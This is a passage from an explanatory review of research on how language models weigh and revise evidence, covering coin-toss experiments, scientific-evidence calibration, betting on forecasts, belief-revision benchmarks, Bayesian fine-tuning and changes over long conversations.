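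The wording of the question accounts for some of the difference. When the question was about the next toss, the small models' estimates followed a record with slopes of 0.43 to 0.66 and a summary with slopes of 0.93 to 1.02. When the question was about 100 tosses, larger models' estimates followed a record more closely than the small models' did, with slopes of 0.59 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B. These two models had not simply counted the heads, because when Li and colleagues asked them for the number of heads in the record, they were right in only 5% and 7% of cases.

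A model can turn a record into a summary, or a summary into a record, by writing it out. After Qwen3-8B counted the heads in a record in writing, its estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.96. When it knew a coin only from a summary, its continuation followed the summary with a slope of 0.27, which rose to 1.03 after it wrote out 16 simulated tosses.

Researchers had already found that the probabilities in a model's stated answers can differ from those in its continuations. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes when it continues a text. An early version of the paper called these probabilities the model's "revealed belief". The researchers later ran the comparison on ten open-weight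 models current in late 2025.

In one of their scenarios, 18% of a hospital's healthcare workers are in surgical wards. Burnout affects 8% of the surgical staff and 16% of the others, while anxiety affects 13% and 10%. For a worker named Sam, whose ward is unknown, the chance of burnout is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%, and the chance of anxiety is 10.5%. When Llama 3.3 70B chose among five figures for Sam's chance of anxiety, it gave the correct one a probability of 99.96%. But when it completed a sentence about what Sam was most likely to suffer from, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%. In the text that followed, it calculated both percentages correctly and still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

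Ten models showed the same pattern with dice and coins. They usually answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their continuations often favoured a less likely outcome. If the prompt mentioned an earlier, independent roll of a die, the models' probabilities for the next roll changed, although they should have stayed equal. Every model favoured the correct result when a hint about a roll left only one possibility, but many did not favour the most likely result when the hint left several.

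Part of this disagreement may arise because one task is harder. The question about Sam asks for one percentage, whereas completing the sentence correctly requires working out and comparing three, with no space to write anything down. The coin task allows a fairer comparison because both readouts have the same correct answer. Mondal and colleagues also did not measure how much more evidence it would take to change either readout.

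*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their errors came from a biased starting point. Flips in the prompt also affected their predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. Li and colleagues attribute this last result partly to the use of next-token probabilities as the readout, because a stated bias barely changes them in small models.

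### What 64 tosses are worth

The models also weighted the two forms of evidence differently. The table shows, for six of the nine models and under each question, how many new tosses a record of 64 tosses was worth and how many a summary of 64 tosses was worth. The correct figure is always 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
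|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave records the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and summaries the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models were no more accurate. Their weights were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models, compared with 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters. When asked about the next toss, the largest models treated a record and a summary alike, but gave both at most half the correct weight.

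Li and colleagues confirmed the difference without using the formula for w. They paired prompts containing a record of 64 tosses with prompts containing a summary, choosing pairs for which a model's estimates of the next toss agreed to within 0.02. They then added the same 16 tosses to both prompts. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did it move about equally, though the table shows that a summary had five times the weight of a record in this model under the other question.

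A high measured weight may not describe how a model treats evidence in any single answer. Given a summary and new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion unchanged in 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses and used the new tosses in various ways in the rest. Suppose a model repeats 0.75 half the time and gives the correct 0.646 the other half. Its average is 0.70, which implies that it treats the summary as worth about 146 tosses, although no single answer does so. Such a model sometimes ignores the new evidence rather than consistently overrating the old.

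The layout of the evidence also affected how strongly the models responded to it. In the continuation, an ideal observer with 64 old tosses would respond to 16 new ones with a slope of 0.20. All three models overreacted when the new tosses were on a separate line and labelled as new, with slopes of 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.76 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the same tosses continued the line of the old record without a label, the slopes fell to 0.00, 0.08 and 0.18, which means that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B nearly ignored them.

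The low weight of records is consistent with the formula fitted by Gupta and colleagues, which discounts earlier tosses slightly with each new one. Li and colleagues note that every model showed this discount. Even a small discount limits how much evidence a model can accumulate. If each toss reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 5%, a record of 64 tosses counts as only about 19. Llama-3.1-8B's continuation shows a similar limit. A record of 64 tosses counted as about 17, and lengthening the record beyond 32 tosses hardly increased its weight.

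### Writing the counts first

Most of these errors disappeared when Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reason in writing before answering. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B weighted 64 tosses as 28 when it saw a record and as 107 when it saw a summary. Reasoning raised the first figure to 63 and lowered the second to 67. With reasoning, all three models weighted 64 tosses as 58 to 67 in either form.

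The models' written reasoning explains this result. After new tosses arrived, the models added the old and new counts and computed one proportion from the total in 94% to 99% of the texts. The answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the written and true counts gave different answers in 183 cases, and the model's answer matched the written count in 179 of them.

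Counting also took most of the tokens. A median answer about a record of 64 tosses took between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, depending on the model, more than twice as many as for a summary. The final answer matched the true counts in 64% to 79% of cases after a record and 94% to 99% after a summary. A summary is therefore better for a model that will reason with the counts. When a model answers directly, a summary can affect its answer much more or much less than the tosses themselves would, which matters for assistants that store summaries of old conversations.

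The newest proprietary models did better than the open-weight ones. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether it saw a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol gave records a weight of 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off, so it was probably adding up the counts. The finding that size does not help is therefore about open-weight models that answer directly. It is unclear why two of the proprietary models come so close to 64, since the companies don't publish their models' sizes or how they produce an answer.

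### Whether the model keeps a count

Li and colleagues propose that each readout is only a fresh estimate from the text. If so, the model keeps no running count of the evidence. The researchers tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from all the text after the record. The model had still processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so any running count could have survived in the activations for those 16. But the record's weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, below the 6.6 of an ordinary 16-toss record. Its content also faded to about a third of its earlier strength.

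Two attempts to give a short record the weight of a long one had little effect. In Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 8 tosses had a weight of about 2 in the continuation, and a record of 64 tosses had a weight of 21. Copying the activations from the last positions of the long record into the short one left the short record's weight at about 2. Adding the average difference between the activations for long and short records left it at 2 to 3.

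These results are evidence against a count stored at the end of the record or along a single direction in the activations, but they don't rule out a count spread across many positions. Hiding tosses removed their content and weight together, so it also could not show whether weight is stored separately.

Li and colleagues also tested the models with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their vector was the average difference between the activations for records with 75% heads and records with 25%. They added it once, at the last few positions of a record of 16 tosses. This changed the continuation in both 8-billion-parameter models about as much as a real difference in the tosses would. They then appended 16 new tosses and measured how much of the change remained. After the new tosses, an ideal observer would keep 53% of the difference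 between two real records of 16 tosses.

| Model | Kept from real records | Kept from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | at most 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 7% to 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 34% to 61% |

In the two smaller models, the steered belief mostly vanished after the new tosses. Distance alone does not explain this, because the belief was still fully in place after an equally long passage about a town library. This fits the idea that these models re-read the text. No tosses support the steered belief, so it is lost once the prompt contains tosses that support a different one.

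Qwen3.8-27B kept steered beliefs at least as well as natural ones, and steering changed its estimate about half as much as real tosses did. Three of every four layers in this model replace attention with a recurrent state, a summary of the earlier text that the model updates as it reads. Such a state might preserve a belief that has no support in the text. But Qwen3.8-27B is also newer and larger than the other two models, and Li and colleagues had no attention-only model of similar size in which they could judge steering, so the difference may have another cause.

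Li and colleagues recorded seven predictions based on the small models the day before they ran the first of the larger ones. The general finding carried over to other models better than the details did. Li and colleagues had predicted that the question changes how much weight a reported probability gets, and that estimates from records and summaries diverge after starting equal. These predictions held in five of six cases. More specific predictions, such as that a summary's weight grows more slowly than the count it states, held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate.

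### A structure the model encodes but struggles to use

In the coin task, the count seems to be missing from the activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a model's activations contain a structure that its answers barely reflect.

They assigned unrelated words at random to the squares of a 16- or 25-square grid, then gave models a long sequence of these words in which each word was a random neighbour of the one before. They also placed words on a line and gave models random pairs of neighbours. The prompt didn't describe the grid or line. As the text grew longer, the distances between the words' activations in the model came to match the distances between their squares.

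Four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters could reliably name a valid next word when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply. The structure was at least as clear in their activations in the second case, so the models had encoded it but did not use it properly. But the effect of moving from message to reply may depend on the model. In the coin task, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation followed a record within the user's message, while Qwen3-8B's did so only at the start of its reply.

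A harder test added about ten examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The open-weight models generally did poorly, with their best accuracy about 40% on the 16-word grid. For one-step rules, that is little better than guessing one of the word's neighbours, which would be right 33% of the time. For two-step rules, it is well above the 7% expected from picking one of the other 15 words at random, so the models may have made some use of the grid.

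Lepori and colleagues checked whether the rule itself was too hard. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid. They also found that the grid structure was less clear in the activations for words in the examples of the rule, where it was needed, than in the activations for the same words in the walk. This resembles how fine-tuned models store some new facts in layers where a later step cannot use them.

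However, a match between distances may overstate what the model has learned. Attention mixes information from nearby words, so words that often appear together may end up with similar activations without forming a map the model could use.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models in 2025 that reason in writing. Some did well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were almost perfect when the prompt listed the coordinates, and they often identified that a walk came from a grid. Telling the models the grid's size and the kind of rule improved their scores but did not eliminate errors. Written reasoning therefore helps less here than in the coin task, perhaps because reconstructing a grid from a walk takes much more work than counting heads.

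### From coins to ordinary evidence

Coin tosses are unusually simple evidence because they are independent, equally reliable and easy to count. Articles and expert opinions have none of these properties, so a model has no obvious number to assign to each one and add to a total.

When a source in the coin task reported a probability without a count of tosses, the weight given to the report varied with the question and the model. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the source's probability at all after 16 new tosses. When asked about the next toss, it gave the same report as much weight as 54 tosses. The prompts included how often the source had been right before, but this doesn't determine how many tosses the report should be worth. The models also used different rules in their written reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the source in 54% of its reasoning texts and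 used only the tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. With reasoning, a report was worth 3 to 9 tosses, depending on the model.

Models also made updates of the wrong size when the evidence came from real scientific experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. A model sees up to 16 related experimental results and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers also showed some results one at a time to measure each update.

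There is no exact formula for the correct answer here, so Igoe and colleagues judged the updates by how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They measured each update as a change in log-odds and calculated a slope, β, which is 1 if updates are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. A Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning had a β of 0.13. When this model multiplies the odds by 8, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.89, the outcomes justify multiplying them by only 8^0.13, or about 1.3, which raises the probability to 0.57.

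Every model had a β below 1, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned at length before answering. This is consistent with the low weight the models gave to records in the coin task, since a model that gives old evidence too little weight will overreact to new results. It also suggests that reasoning corrects the weight mainly when the evidence includes something to count.

In the drug experiments, all but one of the models also gave too much weight to summaries of effects across the whole genome, which are only indirectly relevant to a particular gene. These summaries contain different information from the individual results, so this comparison differs from the one between a record and a summary of the same coin tosses. The models' probabilities also depended on the order of the results, although the same set of results should always lead to the same probability.

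Training on the outcomes reduced the overreaction. Igoe and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model to state probabilities, using a reward that was highest on average when those probabilities were accurate, and the model's β rose to 0.89. A second version, trained as a classifier, made the best forecasts overall but had a β of only 0.41, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee updates of the right size. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities remained well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over only because the benchmark was built so that half of the hypotheses in every field were true, a share that is usually unknown outside a benchmark.

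## Revising a diagnosis and betting on a forecast

Coin tosses and drug experiments can test whether a model's probabilities move by the right amount, but not whether the model acts on them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested both in the same seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had to revise a diagnosis, bet on forecasts and respond to a user who challenged their answers.

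### A diagnosis in two stages

The first experiment used 767 patient records from a public diabetes dataset. Each record lists measurements such as blood glucose, body mass index and age. The researchers split these measurements at random into two parts, showed a model the first part, and asked for a single letter, T if the patient would be classified as diabetic and F if not. They took the probability the model gave to T as its first belief, p₁. They then revealed the other measurements in the same conversation and asked again to get the revised belief, p₂. They also tried asking for a probability in words, but the models often refused.

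As in *BASIL*, the researchers judged the revision against a standard computed from the model's own answers. They asked the model how likely the second set of measurements was with diabetes and without it, then combined these likelihoods with p₁ to compute the implied posterior, p₂*.

The Brier score here measures incoherence as the average of (p₂ − p₂*)², which is zero for a perfectly coherent model. Llama scored 0.06, and the other six models scored between 0.11 and 0.25. A model that was off by 0.24 every time would score about 0.06. A score of 0.25 could mean that every answer was off by 0.5, or that a quarter of the answers were off by 1 and the rest were exact.

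The likelihoods are the weakest part of this test. Few doctors could say how common a particular combination of insulin level, blood pressure and age is among people with diabetes. If a model misjudges these likelihoods, it looks incoherent even when its revision was sound. Suppose p₁ is 0.3 and the new measurements are four times as likely with diabetes as without, so the model correctly revises to 0.63. If the likelihoods it gives when asked separately have a ratio of only 2, then p₂* is 0.46. The squared difference between 0.63 and 0.46 is 0.03, half of Llama's average.

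The paper also scores p₁ and p₂ against the actual diagnosis, which avoids this problem. In every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

How the researchers read the probabilities may explain part of this result. The prompt requires a classification, so a model whose estimate of the chance of diabetes is 70% should answer T every time. If such a model gives T a probability of 0.7, its expected Brier score against the diagnosis is 0.21. If further measurements leave its estimate at 70% but raise its probability of T to 0.99, the expected score worsens to 0.29, even though the model's diagnosis is the same.

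Igoe and colleagues asked models to state probabilities in their biology benchmark, and every model became more confident in the correct answer as results accumulated. But even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer than the models in the diabetes test, did not forecast significantly better than always answering 50%. They gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three quarters of the time, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated sampling. It found that true evidence raised models' confidence, as Bayesian theory requires, but other kinds of evidence often did not have the effect they should.

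### Betting on a forecast

For the betting experiment, Pal and colleagues took 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that all opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers first got the model's own forecast, either as a number it stated or as its probability of answering T. They then showed it the Metaculus forecast as a market price, and it had to bet some of its $100 on yes or no.

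Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 60% and the price is 40%. A contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes then costs 40 cents. If the model stakes a fraction f of its capital on yes, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + 1.5f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Under logarithmic utility, the best stake maximises

0.6 ln(1 + 1.5f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which gives f = 1/3, or about $33 on yes. In general, a belief p above a price q calls for a stake of (p − q) / (1 − q) on yes. Under linear utility, where only the expected gain matters, the model should stake the full $100.

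The models' bets often contradicted their forecasts. In every condition, each model bet on the side its forecast favoured no more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been.

Most of the models could bet correctly in a simple case. On a fair coin with mispriced odds, all except Gemma always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount. The bets on Metaculus questions were not random either, since each model usually chose the same side under both utility functions.

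One objection is that the price is evidence too. It combines the forecasts of at least 100 people, so a sensible model should move its estimate towards it. If the model in the example moves halfway, to 50%, its best stake falls from a third of its capital to a sixth. But it should still bet on yes as long as its estimate stops short of the price. This smaller bet is also closer to the original best bet than no bet would be. Moving partway towards the price therefore doesn't explain the bets on the wrong side or the comparison with never betting.

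Full deference to the price could explain some of the bets on the wrong side. A model that adopts the price as its own estimate has no reason to bet, but the prompt requires a bet, so it might pick a side arbitrarily. About half of its bets would then be on the wrong side, but not a majority.

The design of the prompt suggests two other explanations. First, in their sample prompt, Pal and colleagues tell the model to form its own estimate before betting and allow it to reason. The bet may therefore follow a new estimate, in which case the inconsistency is between two forecasts rather than between a forecast and an action. Second, the prompt includes only one worked example, a bet on yes. A model that imitates it will bet on the wrong side whenever its own forecast is below the price. The models' success with the coin-toss prompt doesn't rule this out, because that prompt had an example for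 each side.

Counting how often a model bets on the wrong side also treats small and large errors alike. With the price at 40%, a $10 bet on no has an expected loss of 17 cents if the model assigns yes a probability of 41%, and $8.33 if it assigns 90%. The belief–action gap would distinguish the two cases because it measures the expected loss.

Calibration did not predict which models would bet consistently. The rank correlations between calibration and betting consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, and with only seven models, none is clearly different from zero. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the exact rates should not be applied to current ones.

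### Giving up an answer under challenge

The third experiment tested whether models give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. Pal and colleagues asked models questions about code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics, replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the model kept its answer.

A user's challenge is evidence, so giving up an answer can be reasonable. Suppose users are twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. An objection then lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.82, or from 0.6 to 0.43, so the model should keep the first answer and reconsider the second. Nobody knows how reliable the imagined user is, so the researchers didn't set a correct rate of giving in. Instead, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between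 confidence and how often the model kept its answer. A score of 1 means the model kept its answers more often in each more confident group, and −1 means it kept them less often.

They measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability the model assigned to "T" when asked whether its answer was true. The second, used only for the three open-weight models, was the share of 100 repeated answers that agreed with the original. The table shows the average score over the four sets of questions.

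| Model | Score using the probability of T | Score using repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |

The two measures of confidence can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. On the general-knowledge questions, Llama scored −0.89 when confidence was measured by the probability of T, and 0.64 when it was measured by repeated answers. By the first measure, Llama tended to give up the answers it was most sure of, while by the second it behaved fairly sensibly. The same problem affects the betting results, since a bet can look inconsistent with one measure of belief but not with another.

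How often a model changes its answers doesn't show whether it changes the right ones. Llama kept 39% of its answers and GPT-4o kept 69%. On average, all seven models kept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was 34 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 8 for GPT-4o mini, which had the highest score in the table.

Telling Llama to stick to confident answers and be flexible about others raised its score with repeated answers from 0.59 to 0.75. Pal and colleagues also computed a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations when it kept an answer and when it changed one. Adding the vector raised Mistral's score on the science questions from −0.47 to 0.46. Those questions include some that they used to build the vector, so the result probably overstates the benefit.

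### Conclusions that should survive new evidence

Tests of revised conclusions need both cases where the answer should change and cases where it should stay the same, because neither giving in less often nor changing more often is always an improvement.

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built an early test of this kind, called Belief-R. In one example, a model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. It should conclude that she will study late. The model then reads one more premise. If the premise is that she will study late if the library stays open, the expected answer changes to "she may or may not study late", because the library might close. If it is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, the conclusion should stay the same, because the textbooks are only another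 reason to study.

Of the roughly 30 models tested, the best averaged about 50% across the two kinds of case. A model would also score 50% by always keeping its first conclusion or by always switching to "may or may not". Models that did well on one kind of case usually did badly on the other, so they may have differed mainly in how readily they changed their answers. Asking for written reasoning did not significantly help.

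The expected answers reflect how people usually read such sentences. In strict logic, the first conclusion still follows whatever happens to the library, and the question is what "necessarily" follows. Some apparent failures to update may therefore be correct deductions.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by stating the rule. In its simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The answer should now change unless B also has the highest score.

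They tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and on adapted versions of three existing benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers after the withdrawal.

| Task | Should stay, immediate answer | Should change, immediate answer | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
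| bAbI (tracking events) | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

All the models had chosen the right candidate before the withdrawal, so the 46.7% measures how often they kept a correct conclusion that still had support. The low scores on the logic tasks are harder to interpret because the models initially answered only 63% and 53% of those questions correctly.

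In some of the written reasoning, the model removed the candidate along with the candidate's priority and compared only the other two. This error is the opposite of the most common one in Belief-R, where many models kept a conclusion they were meant to give up. The difference is probably due to wording, since "withdraw" signals a change and a sentence about library hours does not. In both tests, many models seem to have relied on such signals without working out what the remaining evidence supported.

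In cases where the answer should stay the same, telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on examples helped much more on the task it covered, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other tasks.

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, found both kinds of error in the same models. Its 2,400 scenarios are based on the AGM theory of belief revision, which requires an agent to accept new information, avoid contradictions and leave unrelated beliefs alone. Seven models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, usually met the first two requirements but often changed more than necessary. Over a series of revisions, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models were better at a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.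 Testing only the new fact would have missed most of these errors, as it does for knowledge edits.

### Why larger models can look more coherent

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, reached a more encouraging result than Pal and colleagues. They measured the probabilities that pretrained models, which have had no further training as assistants, assigned to certain continuations. In one case, the text is about literature, the options for the speaker's favourite author include William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

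For evidence x and options c₁ and c₂, the update that the model's own likelihoods imply is

expected = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)],

and the update it makes is

observed = ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

Imran and colleagues calculated the Bayesian coherence coefficient, which is the correlation between the two, over 6,460 cases. The coefficient rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.906). The table shows the smaller and larger models they list for three of the five model families.

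| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the updates. If the expected updates are 1, 2 and 3 and the model makes updates of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the correlation is 1, although each update is only 40% as large as it should be. Pal and colleagues' Brier score would penalise all three, which is partly why a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The tests also differ in that Imran and colleagues used continuations of pretrained models, while Pal and colleagues used one-letter answers from assistants.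 Scale did not help in the diabetes test, where Llama 3.1 8B was more coherent than Gemini 2.5 Pro and predicted the diagnosis better.

The slopes below 1 mean that the models updated less than their own likelihoods implied. Igoe and colleagues found that models overreact to scientific evidence, but they compared the updates with what turned out to be true, so both findings can be true. For example, a model's likelihoods might imply multiplying the odds by 16, while the outcomes justify multiplying them by only 2. If the model multiplies them by 4, it updates less than its likelihoods imply but more than the outcomes justify.

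The order effects in the biology benchmark show that the models are incoherent, even without known likelihoods or outcomes. Models gave more weight to results they saw earlier. Igoe and colleagues measured this bias in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which 1 deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. Their trained classifier, which made the best forecasts, had a bias of 1.01 decibans, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.56. Written reasoning reduced the bias by about 0.5 decibans, both in the original Qwen3 model and after training.

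They also checked whether a supporting result and a refuting one together change the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects, as they should. Qwen3 without reasoning was off by 7.5 decibans, a factor of 5.7 in the odds. Training it to state accurate probabilities reduced the error to less than 1 deciban, but the classifier was still off by 4.2 decibans.

The bias towards early results is the opposite of what happened in the coin experiments, where models discounted earlier tosses. The difference may arise because tosses are interchangeable, whereas the first result about a drug can affect how a model interprets later ones. Neither study tested this explanation.

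### Training a model to use its beliefs

When an action doesn't fit the evidence, either the model's belief is wrong or the model fails to act on it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tried to separate these causes using a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights for a user and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops stay fixed, so the model can gradually work them out.

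The researchers compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B from an earlier study. One was trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which uses only information from the earlier rounds, and the other to predict the user's true choice. The earlier rounds often don't provide enough information to determine that choice, so even the ideal assistant matches it only 81% of the time in the fifth round. Training on the assistant's recommendations teaches a model what to conclude from limited evidence, including in cases where the best guess turns out to be wrong.

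The Bayes-trained model agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices and about a third, the level expected by chance, for the original model. Reordering the first four rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, whereas the order of results did matter in the biology benchmark. The flight task always has the same format and both models had trained on it, so the reordering result doesn't show that they would ignore order in other tasks.

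Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained probes on the activations to decode both the model's belief about the user's preferences and its policy, meaning the probability of recommending each flight. When the decoded policy was closer to the ideal assistant's, the model's actual recommendations were closer too. The accuracy of the decoded belief was not related to how close the recommendations were to the ideal assistant's.

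Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the belief is irrelevant. They read the policy at the position just before the model names a flight, so it is almost the same as the output. To reach a recommendation from a belief, the model has to combine it with the three flights on offer, and many different beliefs lead to the same recommendation. If one flight is both cheapest and fastest, a model that overestimates how much the user cares about price will still choose correctly. When the flights are nearly equal in value, even an accurate belief may not prevent a mistake.

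Changing the belief directly is a better test of whether the model uses it. The researchers replaced part of the model's activations with the average pattern for a strong preference, such as a dislike of long flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. Averaged over these two kinds of case, the Bayes-trained model was right 77% of the time and the other model 52%, which is close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A probe could still read the belief in the upper layers, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

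Swapping beliefs between the models showed that a model's score depends on both its beliefs and how it uses them. Beliefs from the Bayes-trained model raised the other model's score from 52% to 61%, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 77% to 61%. However, the researchers chose the layers and positions for the swaps to suit the Bayes-trained model, so the test may underestimate how much the other model uses its beliefs.

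They also bypassed the last step by calculating the best flight exactly from each model's decoded beliefs. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by only 2 percentage points for the Bayes-trained model, but by 9 points, to 78%, for the model trained on true choices. That model's activations therefore held useful information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

Igoe and colleagues found a similar loss when models had to choose which experiment to run next. After training, one of their models stated well-calibrated probabilities, but when asked directly to pick an experiment, it did no better than the other models prompted this way. The trained models' probabilities led to better choices only when the researchers used them to calculate how much each experiment could be expected to reduce uncertainty, then ran the one with the highest value. The first experiment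 chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 when any model chose directly.

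## How long conversations change stated opinions, tool choices and internal representations

The diagnosis and betting tests gave models one or two new pieces of evidence. A long conversation keeps adding arguments, documents and the model's own earlier replies, so it can show whether one readout changes before another. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared what models said with what they did. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined models' activations.

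### Ask, talk or read, ask again

In Geng and colleagues' experiments, a model first gives an opinion on a question and makes a decision that implies a stance on it. The model then takes part in a conversation or reads something, and finally faces the same question and decision again.

The middle stage takes one of four forms. In a debate, two models from different companies start with opposing views and try to convince each other. In persuasion, one model spends ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with an assigned technique: information, values, norms, empathy or "elite cues", meaning the support of admired people. In the reading task, the model summarises up to 80,000 words of a political text, such as Marx's *Capital* or Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. In the research task, it searches the web for material about such a text and writes a report. The texts in the reading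 task were only in the prompt and the model's weights did not change, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an article by Jiayi Geng, describes the reading as training.

The debates and persuasion covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that one model answers and another refuses. Reading and research covered 51 political topics, such as gun control.

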